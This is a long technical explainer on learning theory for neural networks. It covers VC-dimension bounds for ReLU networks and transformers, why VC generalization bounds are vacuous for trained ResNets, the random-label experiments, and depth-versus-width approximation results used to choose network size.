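Each input corresponds to a pair (s, t), where s runs from 1 to N and t from 1 to B. The input consists of two lists, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 is at position s in the first list and position t in the second. There are NB inputs, and the network must be able to give them any combination of labels. Its first layer has N weights, and the binary digits of weight number s are the labels of (s, 1), (s, 2), ..., (s, B).

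The first layer multiplies the N weights by the first list. All the products are zero except one, so the layer returns weight s. The following layers extract its digits. Suppose the labels are 1, 0 and 1, which makes the weight 0.101 in binary, or 0.625 in decimal. The weight is at least ½, so the first digit is 1. Doubling the weight and subtracting that digit leaves 0.25, which is below ½, so the second digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. The network then uses the second list to select digit t as its output.

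A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump at ½. But it only has to be correct on numbers with B binary digits, and neighbouring ones are 2^−B apart, so a steep enough ramp between two neighbours can replace the jump.

Extracting one digit takes a fixed number of layers and parameters, so the network can read order L digits from each of order W stored weights, which gives a VC dimension of order WL. The refinement extracts r digits at a time. A block of five layers and about (11 + r)2^r parameters tests which of 2^r equal intervals contains the number, which determines its first r digits. If r is about half of log₂(W/L), the blocks stay within the parameter limit and the network reads order L log(W/L) digits from each stored weight.

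By the published parameter counts, a network with 100 million parameters and 98 layers has room for 19 blocks. At ten digits per block, it can read 190 digits. The blocks use about 410,000 parameters, which leaves 99.6 million to store labels. The VC dimension is therefore at least 18.9 billion, or 189 times the number of parameters.

This figure depends on exact real arithmetic. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, not 190. If each parameter had 32 bits, 3.2 billion bits would describe the whole network, so its VC dimension could not exceed 3.2 billion. The bound for real-valued weights can therefore overstate the capacity of a network on an actual computer.

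Bartlett and colleagues also proved that digit extraction cannot give a stronger lower bound. Reading the last of B digits means deciding whether a whole number below 2^B is odd or even, so the answer switches 2^B − 1 times as the number increases. A piecewise linear network with a single input has at most about (cW/L)^L straight pieces, for some constant c. This limits B to order L log(W/L).

The VC dimension concerns only the most favourable set of inputs. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) considers a stronger requirement, that the network can fit every labelling of every set of N points in the unit ball that are at least δ apart. If δ shrinks like a power of N, a network can do this once width² × depth² is of order N, up to logarithmic factors. Since a network has roughly width² × depth parameters, this quantity is again the number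 of parameters times depth. The proof constructs such networks explicitly, but gradient descent has not been proved to find them.

### Effective depth and the position of the weights

The bound WL log W treats every parameter as if it sat in the first layer. Bartlett and colleagues obtained a sharper version by keeping the sum of the Vᵢ. They define the effective depth as

L̄ = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_L)/W

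and their upper bound for ReLU networks is of order L̄W log U. A parameter in layer i contributes to Vᵢ and to every later term, L − i + 1 times in all. The effective depth is therefore the average, over all parameters, of the number of layers from the parameter to the output, counting its own layer.

Suppose a network has ten layers. If its parameters are spread evenly across them, the effective depth is 5.5. If 90% are in the first layer and the rest in the last, it is 9.1. If 10% are in the first layer and the rest in the last, it is 1.9. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound on VC dimension is nearly five times as large in the second case as in the third, although the number of parameters and layers is the same.

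Weights near the input contribute more to the VC dimension because they can change the activation pattern in every later layer, dividing weight space further each time. A weight in the last layer can change only the final sum. The lower-bound construction relies on the same asymmetry, since it stores digits in the first layer's weights and uses the later layers to extract them. If the digits were stored in the last layer, no layers would remain to extract them. This asymmetry concerns the range of functions a network can compute, not which weights matter most in a trained network.

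### Transformers and the length of the context

A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, takes a sequence of T tokens, which are short pieces of text. In its attention layers, each position computes scores for other positions and forms a weighted average of their contents. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Every position uses the same weights, so a longer context increases the amount of computation but not the number of weights. Two papers from 2026 bound the effect of context length on the VC dimension under different assumptions.

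*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies transformers with hard attention, which averages only the positions with the highest score. Their feed-forward layers use ReLU, and they omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real transformers. The positional encoding (the numbers that mark each token's position) can take any form, but it is fixed and does not count towards the parameters. For each choice of W, L and T, the largest VC dimension of these transformers lies between order WL log(TW/L) and order WL log(TW).

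The upper bound comes from the same division of weight space into cells. With hard attention, the output also depends on which positions score highest. To fix that choice, each cell must also fix the sign of the difference between every two scores that a position compares. This takes on the order of T³ comparisons for each attention head and input. By Warren's lemma, the number of polynomials enters the bound through a logarithm, so the factor of T³ contributes only 3 log T.

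For the lower bound, the context serves as a lookup table. Suppose there are eight context positions, numbered 0 to 7, and three points to label. In the input for the first point, each position holds the first digit of its own number in binary. The inputs for the second and third points hold the second and third digits. To label the points 1, 1 and 0, the network only has to read position 6, which is 110 in binary. With T context positions, one stored position therefore supplies about log₂ T labels.

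A single weight can store L such positions, one for each layer to look up. Attention finds the right one because the score 2rt − t² is highest at the whole number t nearest to the stored number r. The feed-forward network then subtracts t and rescales the remainder, so that the nearest whole number is the next position. Storing positions this way in a number of weights proportional to W gives order WL log T labels, and the ReLU networks inside the transformer give the other term, WL log(W/L).

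Yang, Srebro and Li extend the analysis to models that write T′ intermediate tokens before they answer. If the training data include those tokens and some model in the class reproduces them exactly, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is of order WL log((T + T′)W). This number therefore also grows only logarithmically with the length of the reasoning.

Real transformers generally use softmax attention, which weights each position by the exponential of its score. Warren's lemma covers polynomials but not exponentials. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of standard transformers by counting their operations as well as their parameters, but notes that this bound should be tighter.

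*VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers transformers with softmax attention, layer normalisation and several layers. For a network of fixed size, it gives an upper bound of order n⁴, where n is the input length and the constant depends on the network. The proof replaces Warren's lemma with a theorem by Khovanskii on equations that combine polynomials and exponentials. This theorem bounds the number of separate pieces in the solution set, and the logarithm of the bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention needs one exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials is of order n² and its square is of order n⁴. The same theorem implies that a fixed transformer cannot extract digit number k of an input number if k grows faster than n⁴.

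Their lower bound, of order n, uses a transformer that can compute any function of the number of ones in an n-bit string by changing only its positional encoding. Choosing a new encoding for each labelling amounts to adjusting about n numbers, whereas the proof of the upper bound keeps the number of parameters fixed. The lower bound is therefore weak evidence about a transformer whose encoding cannot change.

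| | Hard attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | W, L and context length T | Input length n only |
| Layer normalisation | None | Allowed |
| Positional encoding | Fixed | Changes with the labelling in the lower bound |
| Lower bound | WL log(TW/L) | n |
| Upper bound | WL log(TW) | n⁴ |

The difference is large for long contexts. Increasing the context from a thousand tokens to a million doubles log T but multiplies n⁴ by 10¹². It is not known how much of this gap reflects a real difference between the two kinds of attention and how much comes from the method of proof.

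Both results bound the VC dimension for a fixed input length. A class that must handle inputs of every length can have infinite VC dimension. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* proves this for a class of transformers whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. Limiting the size of the weights does not by itself keep the VC dimension finite, because small weights can still have unlimited precision. The same paper obtains a finite measure of the class's size by comparing numerical outputs only to within a chosen accuracy. If the attention and output weights are bounded, a finite set of predictors comes that close to every predictor in the class, whatever the context length.

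## The error bound that VC dimension gives, and why it is loose for trained networks

Under 0/1 loss, a function's risk is the proportion of mistakes it makes on new examples. If a class of functions has VC dimension d, the largest difference between risk and training error over the class is at most of order √(d log(n/d)/n) for n training examples, whatever the distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved the inequality behind this bound in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. The derivation first bounds the difference for one function, then extends the bound to the whole class.

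### Deriving the bound

For a function f fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is far from the risk:

P(|Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, the chance of a difference of one percentage point or more is at most 2e^(−10), or about 1 in 11,000.

The inequality does not cover a function chosen after seeing the data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an extreme case. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label is −1 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. A classifier returns the stored label for any input in the training set and 1 for every other input. Its training error is zero and its risk is ½, however large the training set.

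For a class of M functions, one can add up the M chances of failure. This is the union bound, and it gives a probability of at most 2Me^(−2nε²) that any function in the class has a gap of ε or more. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

√((log(2M) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

The bound depends only on the logarithm of M, so enlarging the class loosens it only slightly at first. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.6 percentage points for one function and 1.3 for a million.

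For an infinite class, the sum of the chances is infinite. The class still produces only finitely many labellings of the training inputs, but two functions that agree on those inputs can have different risks, so counting labellings is not enough on its own. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the risk with the error on a second, independent sample of n examples. Textbooks call this second sample a ghost sample because nobody has to collect it.

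Let R′ₙ(f) be the error of f on the ghost sample, and suppose some function in the class has a gap above ε on the training sample. The ghost sample had no part in singling out this function, so its ghost error is an ordinary average. With probability at least ½ it lies within ε/2 of the risk, by Chebyshev's inequality, provided n ≥ 2/ε². The function's errors on the two samples then differ by more than ε/2. Writing Δ for the largest gap in the class, as before, this gives

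P(Δ > ε) ≤ 2 P(some f has |Rₙ(f) − R′ₙ(f)| > ε/2)

The right-hand side depends only on how the functions label 2n inputs. Functions that label all of them identically make the same mistakes, so there are at most Π(2n) distinct cases to consider, where Π is the growth function.

Take one of these labellings and think of the 2n examples as a pack of cards, with a mark on each example that the labelling gets wrong. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so every order of the pack is equally likely. Shuffling it and dealing two hands of n cards will usually give both hands a similar number of marks. The chance that the proportions differ by at least ε/2 is at most 2e^(−nε²/8). A union bound over the labellings, with the factor of 2 from the previous step, gives Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality:

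P(Δ > ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) e^(−nε²/8)

If the class can label any number of inputs in every possible way, then Π(2n) = 2^(2n), which grows faster than the exponential term shrinks, and the inequality is useless. A finite VC dimension prevents this. The polynomial limit on the growth function from the previous section, known as the Sauer-Shelah lemma, gives Π(2n) ≤ (2en/d)^d when 2n ≥ d. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

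|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ √((8/n)[d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)])

For a linear classifier with ten inputs, d = 11. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13.6 percentage points. The simpler expression √(d/n) gives only 1.5 points, so the constants and the logarithm matter a good deal. The constants vary between textbooks.

### Why no distribution-free bound can be much smaller

A bound that must hold for every distribution cannot be much tighter than this one. To see why, take d inputs that the class shatters and a distribution that draws each of them with equal probability. For each input, a coin toss decides in advance which label has probability ½ + γ, and the other label has probability ½ − γ. The class can produce every labelling of these inputs, so it contains the best possible classifier.

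The learner sees about n/d examples of each input, and its best strategy is to predict the label it saw more often there. Let γ = ½√(d/n), with n much larger than d. The observed frequency of a label then has a standard deviation of about γ, so the more frequent label is wrong about 16% of the time. Each wrong choice raises the error at that input by 2γ, which is √(d/n). The expected estimation error is therefore about 0.16√(d/n) for even the best learning algorithm. The upper bound differs only in its constant and the logarithm, and later proofs remove the logarithm.

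The result is worse with few examples. Suppose the class shatters 2n inputs, all equally likely, and a coin toss fixes the label of each one. There is no noise, so some function in the class has zero risk. But n examples reveal at most n labels, and any prediction on the remaining inputs, at least half of the total, has a ½ chance of being wrong. The expected risk is therefore at least ¼. Since this is an average over labellings, for every learning algorithm there is at least one labelling on which its expected risk is ¼ or more.

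This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the VC dimension is infinite, the argument works for every n, so no amount of data is enough for all distributions. *Statistical Learning Theory* states that minimising the training error approaches the best risk in the class on every distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

### What the bound does not depend on

Because the bound covers every distribution, it uses almost no information about the specific problem. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) lists three things missing from worst-case counting: the structure of the data distribution, the path of the optimiser, and the particular solution that training reaches.

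The bound does not depend on the input distribution because the growth function is a maximum over all possible sets of n inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a sharper condition that does depend on the distribution. They showed that uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings the class produces on a random sample, divided by the sample size n, tends to zero as n grows. If only 1,000 different inputs ever occur, no class can label a sample of them in more than 2^1,000 ways, however large the sample, so uniform convergence holds even for a class with infinite VC dimension. The sharper condition is hard to use, though, because checking it requires knowing the distribution.

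The VC bound also treats simple and complicated functions alike. Nearly every network class contains the two constant classifiers, which give every input the same label. With 50,000 examples, the bound for a class of only two functions guarantees that the gap between training and test error is at most 0.7 percentage points for each, but the VC bound allows the constant classifiers the same gap as every other function in the network's class.

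The bound also doesn't depend on the training method, because uniform convergence covers whichever function training returns. *Statistical Learning Theory* describes this as both a strength and a weakness. The guarantee still applies when a learning algorithm fails to minimise the training error, as many do, but a bound that used more information about the chosen function could be more accurate.

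### The bound for ResNets on CIFAR-10

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained six ResNets of increasing depth on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to test their own complexity measure. They estimated each network's VC dimension as WL log W, where W is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. The table adds √(d/n), calculated from their estimates.

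| Network | Parameters | VC estimate d | √(d/n) | Training error | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 37 | 0.16% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 463,000 | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 62 | 0.03% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-44 | 657,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 88 | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 851,000 | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 114 | 0.00% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-74 | 1,142,000 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 154 | 0.00% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-110 | 1,724,000 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 233 | 0.00% | 5.8% |

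An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 37 is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error rate. The bound also puts the networks in the wrong order. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-110, √(d/n) rises about sixfold while the measured gap falls by nearly a quarter. The small rise in the gap between ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 is within the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images, but the overall fall is much too large to be sampling error.

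The same mismatch appeared when Li and Xu varied width instead of depth. On MNIST, they trained fully connected networks whose VC estimates differed by a factor of 23. The gap stayed between 1.6% and 2.2%, with no clear trend.

The VC estimates are rough because they omit the theorem's unknown constant, treat the ResNets as fully connected networks, and use VC dimension, which applies to two classes, although CIFAR-10 has ten. Even so, CIFAR-10 has far too few training images for the bound to be informative. With d = 6.7 × 10⁷, guaranteeing a gap below ten percentage points would take about 580 billion training images under the full formula, or 6.7 billion under √(d/n) with a constant of 1.

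In this range √(d/n) is also larger than the proof requires. A class cannot label 2n inputs in more than 2^(2n) ways, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequality never gives a bound above about 3.3, however large d is. The bound takes that value for any class that shatters 100,000 inputs or more. If Li and Xu's estimates are right, all six networks do, so the bound is about 3.3 for each and cannot be used to tell which will predict best.

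Accounting for finite precision still gives a vacuous bound that rises with network size. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, ResNet-20 can compute at most 2^(8.6 million) functions, and the bound for finite classes is 7.7. For ResNet-110, it is 19.6.

A different bound applies when the training error is zero. Zhao derives it by noting that a function with risk above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). With M functions, the risk is then at most (log M + log(1/δ))/n. This bound has no square root, so it shrinks faster as n grows, but it is smaller than the square-root bound only if log M is well below n. For ResNet-110, the zero-error bound is about 765.

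If a class shattered 67 million inputs, then for any learning algorithm, there would be a labelling of those inputs on which its expected error after 50,000 examples was at least 49.96%, by the no-free-lunch argument. ResNet-20 misclassified only 7.7% of the test photographs, so labelling photographs is evidently a far easier problem for it than the worst case.

Li and Xu trained these networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. Both techniques may have reduced the gap. The VC bound still holds for networks trained this way, but neither technique makes it smaller.

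### Training on random labels

The fault could still lie in the estimates rather than the approach, if the networks can produce far fewer labellings of real photographs than the VC formula suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks using the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings as for the true labels. They used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation in the runs below.

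| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and their test accuracy was then about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, they all reached 100% training accuracy. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

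The result also held on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes. The Inception V3 network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning, but its test accuracy was 0.11%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports similar behaviour for most, if not all, overparameterised architectures.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, and the networks fitted those images too. They began to fit the noise sooner than they began to fit real photographs with random labels. The researchers suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

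These experiments imply that the VC dimension really is large. If the ten classes are split into two groups of five, a network that fits the random labels also fits a random two-way labelling of the 50,000 photographs. If the VC dimension of these two-way classifiers were 24,500 or less, then by the Sauer-Shelah lemma they could produce fewer than 1 in 20,000 of all possible labellings, and a random one would almost certainly not be among them. The VC dimension is therefore very probably above 24,500, which makes √(d/n) at least 0.7. The bound would be useless even if Li and Xu's estimates were thousands of times too high.

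Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can be much smaller than theirs and still fit any labels. For n distinct inputs of k numbers each, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights is enough. The construction is short:

1. Choose one weighted sum of the k input numbers that gives every example a different value, and sort the examples by it.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Unit j is zero up to a point between the values of examples j − 1 and j, and rises after it, so it has no effect on the earlier examples.
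3. Set the output weights in order. The first makes the output right on example 1, the second corrects example 2 without disturbing example 1, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues cropped 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to 2,352 numbers each, and for these the theorem's design needs 102,352 weights. Their smallest network had about twelve times as many. The theorem covers only that design, so the evidence for the networks in the table is experimental.

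### What the random-label experiments rule out

The small Inception network's gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Both runs used the same class of functions, number of examples, images and training algorithm. A bound that is valid for every distribution must also be valid for random labels, so it must be at least about 90 points in that case. If the bound depends only on what the two runs share, it must be just as large for the true labels, and so it cannot explain a gap of 14.

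This argument rules out the VC dimension of the whole class as an explanation, whatever its exact value. It also rules out the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well, on average, its functions can match random plus and minus signs on the training inputs. For a class that can fit almost any labels, this is close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm that measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case. Uniform stability does not depend on how the labels were produced.

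The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on quantities that can differ between the two runs. For instance, the trained weights may be larger after training on random labels, or the network may separate the classes less clearly. Such a bound could in principle be small for true labels and large for random ones.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but the test error rose gradually towards 90%. The networks therefore still learned something about the uncorrupted labels from partly corrupted training sets, even though they also fitted the wrong labels. The experiments do not show that a network trained on true labels merely memorises them.

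The evidence on regularisation is more mixed. Switching off both weight decay and random cropping reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise. Regularisation did sometimes prevent memorisation, since AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10. But Inception V3 still reached 91.2% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

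### In defence of the bound

A defender of VC theory can reply that an upper bound can be loose and still be correct. If the theorem bounds the gap at 37 and the gap turns out to be 0.075, the theorem holds. It also holds if the bound rises from one network to the next while the gap falls, because upper bounds on two gaps don't determine which gap is larger.

The lower bounds strengthen the defence. For some distributions, learning is as slow as the theory says, so nobody can obtain a much tighter guarantee without assuming something about the data, the training method or the solution. The guarantee is also informative when the VC dimension is far below the number of examples. The class can then fit few of the possible labellings, so a good fit to the data is unlikely to be a coincidence.

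This reply holds for the theorem but not for a common use of it, structural risk minimisation. This classical method for choosing a model's size adds the bound to the training error and picks the class with the smallest total. It treats the upper bound as an estimate of the gap, so the order in which the bound ranks the models matters. The ResNets' training errors differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas √(d/n) rises from 37 to 233. The method would therefore choose ResNet-20, which had the highest test error of the six.

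## What width and depth gain in approximation, and when a VC count picks the right network size

Choosing among the six ResNets by the sum of training error and a VC bound would have selected the worst one. But a similar count does give a near-optimal network size when the type of target function is known in advance and the network grows with the number of examples.

### Universal approximation gives no size

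George Cybenko proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the cube [0, 1]^d as closely as one likes, a result that Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, calls the standard classical one on what networks can represent. Here d is the number of inputs. As Jiao and colleagues note, the same is true of every continuous activation that is not a polynomial. (With a polynomial activation of degree p, a network with one hidden layer computes only polynomials of degree p or less, however wide it is.)

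The theorem implies that approximation error tends to zero as width grows, but it doesn't give the rate. The width needed for an error of 0.1 could be 10 or 10^100. For a target with one input and a slope of at most 1, about T ReLU units are enough to interpolate linearly between evenly spaced points, with an error of at most 1/T. A grid with the same spacing in 20 dimensions has about T^20 points, so an error of 0.1 would take something like 10^20 points. Doing much better than a grid requires a further assumption about the target.

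### Barron's rate for wide networks

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed that the target function does not have too much high-frequency variation. Any reasonable function is a mixture of waves, and the first moment of its Fourier transform, C, is the sum of each wave's amplitude times its frequency. If C is finite, some network with k sigmoidal hidden units (units that rise smoothly from one level to another) approximates the target with a mean squared error of order C²/k.

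A sampling argument explains the rate. Each wave varies in only one direction, so it can be built from step-shaped units that vary in the same direction, and faster waves need steps with a greater total height. The target is then an average of infinitely many such units, each multiplied by a number of order C. The average of k of these units drawn independently at random equals the target in expectation, and its variance is of order C²/k because the variance of an average of k independent draws falls as 1/k. The expected squared error is therefore of order C²/k, and at least one set of k units must have a squared error no larger than the expected value.

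The exponent of k does not depend on the number of inputs, d. Barron contrasted this with expansions in k fixed functions, where only the coefficients can change. For the same targets, the worst-case squared error of these expansions cannot fall faster than k^(−2/d). With 20 inputs, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many terms in a fixed expansion, but only twice as many hidden units in a network. The network needs fewer additional units because training can align them with the directions that matter for a particular target. Its error can still depend on the number of inputs through C, which grows exponentially with d for some families of functions.

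### What depth adds: the repeated sawtooth

Telgarsky's example starts from a function with a single tooth, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

m(x) = 2x for x up to ½, and 2(1 − x) from ½ to 1

Two ReLU units compute m on this interval, since m(x) = 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0). A deep network applies m repeatedly, using one hidden layer of two units each time.

| Input x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
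|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| After two layers | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After three layers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As x goes from 0 to ½, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer produces a complete tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first layer's output falls back to 0, and the second layer produces another tooth. Each further layer doubles the number of teeth, so k layers produce 2^(k−1) teeth, made of 2^k straight pieces.

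In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the output at one point, so m units give at most m + 1 pieces. Each unit in a second layer can switch on or off once within every existing piece, which raises the limit to (m + 1)². With l hidden layers of m units, the limit is (m + 1)^l. Width is the base of this expression and depth is the exponent. The sawtooth with 20 repetitions has 1,048,576 pieces, and networks of several shapes can compute it exactly:

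| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 3,145,729 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,052,673 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 3,265 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 121 |

None of these widths could be reduced by more than one unit, because of the limit on pieces. Allowing some error does not let the shallow network be much smaller either. Telgarsky took 2^k evenly spaced points with alternating labels, which the deep network classifies perfectly. For k = 20, his counting argument shows that every network with one hidden layer of up to 131,071 units misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

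*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to average error and to other kinds of network. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units by at least 1/64 on average over the input cube. Zhao states a version in which the deeper network needs only on the order of k² layers.

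These theorems concern one specially built function for each k, and Telgarsky acknowledged that such functions are not representative of functions in general. The sawtooth also has slope 2^k, so when k is 20, changing the input by one part in a million can move the output from 0 to 1. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) measured the size of a ReLU network by the magnitude of its weights instead of the number of weights. Under their measure, the size needed to represent a sawtooth of slope 2^k grows exponentially with k at every depth. For functions of one input, they proved that adding layers enlarges the class of functions of a given size by at most a constant factor. The sawtooth therefore shows that depth saves parameters, but the saving relies on layers that each double the slope.

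### Smooth functions and the number of inputs

The sawtooth is useful for approximating much gentler functions too. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used it to compute squares. Let gₛ be the sawtooth after s layers. Then

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4^m

with an error of at most 1/4^(m+1). At x = 3/8, the first three terms of the correction from the table are 12/64, 2/64 and 1/64, and subtracting them from 24/64 leaves 9/64, which is exactly (3/8)². Each extra layer costs a fixed number of units and cuts the largest error to a quarter. In a network with one hidden layer, the same improvement takes about twice as many units.

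A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], and therefore polynomials. Yarotsky covered the input cube with a grid, approximated the target near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial, and blended the polynomials. If the target has derivatives up to order β, all at most 1 in size, a network with depth of order log(1/ε) and order ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε) weights approximates it to within ε everywhere. The same architecture works for every such target, with different weights.

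The number of inputs, d, is now in the exponent. For β = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the formula gives 10 weights for two inputs and 10 billion for twenty. Smoother functions need fewer weights because the exponent is d/β. Depth also has to grow, though slowly. Yarotsky proved that with a fixed number H of hidden layers, approximating any curved function with continuous second derivatives takes at least order ε^(−1/(2H)) units, because a limited number of straight pieces can follow a curve only so closely.

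### How VC dimension limits approximation from below

Yarotsky used VC dimension to show that a better construction mostly cannot avoid the exponent d/β. The idea is that a class able to approximate many different functions must also be able to produce many different labellings.

If a network architecture can approximate every target whose slope is at most 1 in every direction (the case β = 1) to within less than 0.01, its VC dimension is at least 25^d, where d is the number of inputs. Dividing the input cube into 25 intervals along each axis gives 25^d small cubes, and a target can have either a cone of height 0.02 or nothing at the centre of each. The cones do not overlap, so every arrangement of them is an allowed target. A network that approximates one of these targets to within less than 0.01 outputs more than 0.01 at the centres with a cone and less than 0.01 at the others. Thresholding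 the output at 0.01 can therefore recover any arrangement, so the class shatters all 25^d centres. The lower bound is 25 with one input, 15,625 with three, and about 10^14 with ten.

For functions of smoothness β, the cones become smooth bumps with height proportional to the grid spacing to the power β, and a network needs a VC dimension of at least order ε^(−d/β) to reach worst-case error ε. A ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W, so its worst-case error cannot fall faster than (WL)^(−β/d), up to logarithmic factors. Yarotsky's construction therefore uses nearly as few weights as possible for its depth.

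Much deeper networks can do better with the same number of weights. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm*, summarise later work in which specially designed networks reach the (WL)^(−β/d) limit at depths up to order W by extracting digits stored in their weights. At depth of order W, the error falls as W^(−2β/d). This extra gain requires weights that can jump when the target changes slightly. Yarotsky also recalls an older theorem showing that if the weights must vary continuously with the target, a network of any depth needs order ε^(−d/β) weights to reach error ε.

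The cone argument requires the network to be accurate at every centre. A network could be wrong near all the centres and still have a small average error, so the argument does not directly apply to squared loss. Achour and colleagues handled average error by counting functions instead of labellings. A class that approximates many targets that are far apart on average must also contain many functions that are far apart, and a class with a small VC-type dimension does not. For smooth targets, the limits are the same as before, up to logarithms, but for functions that increase in every input, the limit depends on the error measure.

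### Choosing the size that balances both errors

A high VC dimension is thus unavoidable if a network is to approximate a rich set of functions, and it also raises the bound on estimation error. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, put the two together for one hidden layer of k units and n training examples. Up to constants, the excess risk under squared loss is at most

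C²/k + (kd/n) log n

The first term is Barron's earlier approximation rate. The second is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at k = C√(n/(d log n)), where it equals 2C√(d log n/n). With ten inputs, 50,000 examples, C = 1 and all constants set to one, the best width is about 22 units, or 265 parameters. Since C is usually unknown, Barron also analysed choosing k from the data by adding a complexity penalty to the training error, and obtained similar bounds.

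The estimation term here is proportional to the parameter count divided by n, whereas the general VC bound involves a square root. Squared loss allows this improvement because, as a function gets closer to the best prediction, the difference between their losses on each example shrinks and fluctuates less. We can therefore estimate a small excess risk from n examples more precisely than a large one. Averaging within bins had the same kind of estimation error, 0.2k/n.

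For smooth targets and deep ReLU networks, *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* makes the balance with a VC-type count directly. *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018) adds an estimation term of order (WL log U)(log n)/n, for a network with U units, to the square of Yarotsky's error. Ignoring logarithms, this means minimising

W^(−2β/d) + W/n

which gives W of order n^(d/(2β+d)) and an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)). No method of any kind can improve on that exponent over all targets of smoothness β. The VC count therefore leads to the right size, up to logarithms. For a million examples and β = 2, with constants and logarithms left out, the results are:

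| Inputs d | Parameters W | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
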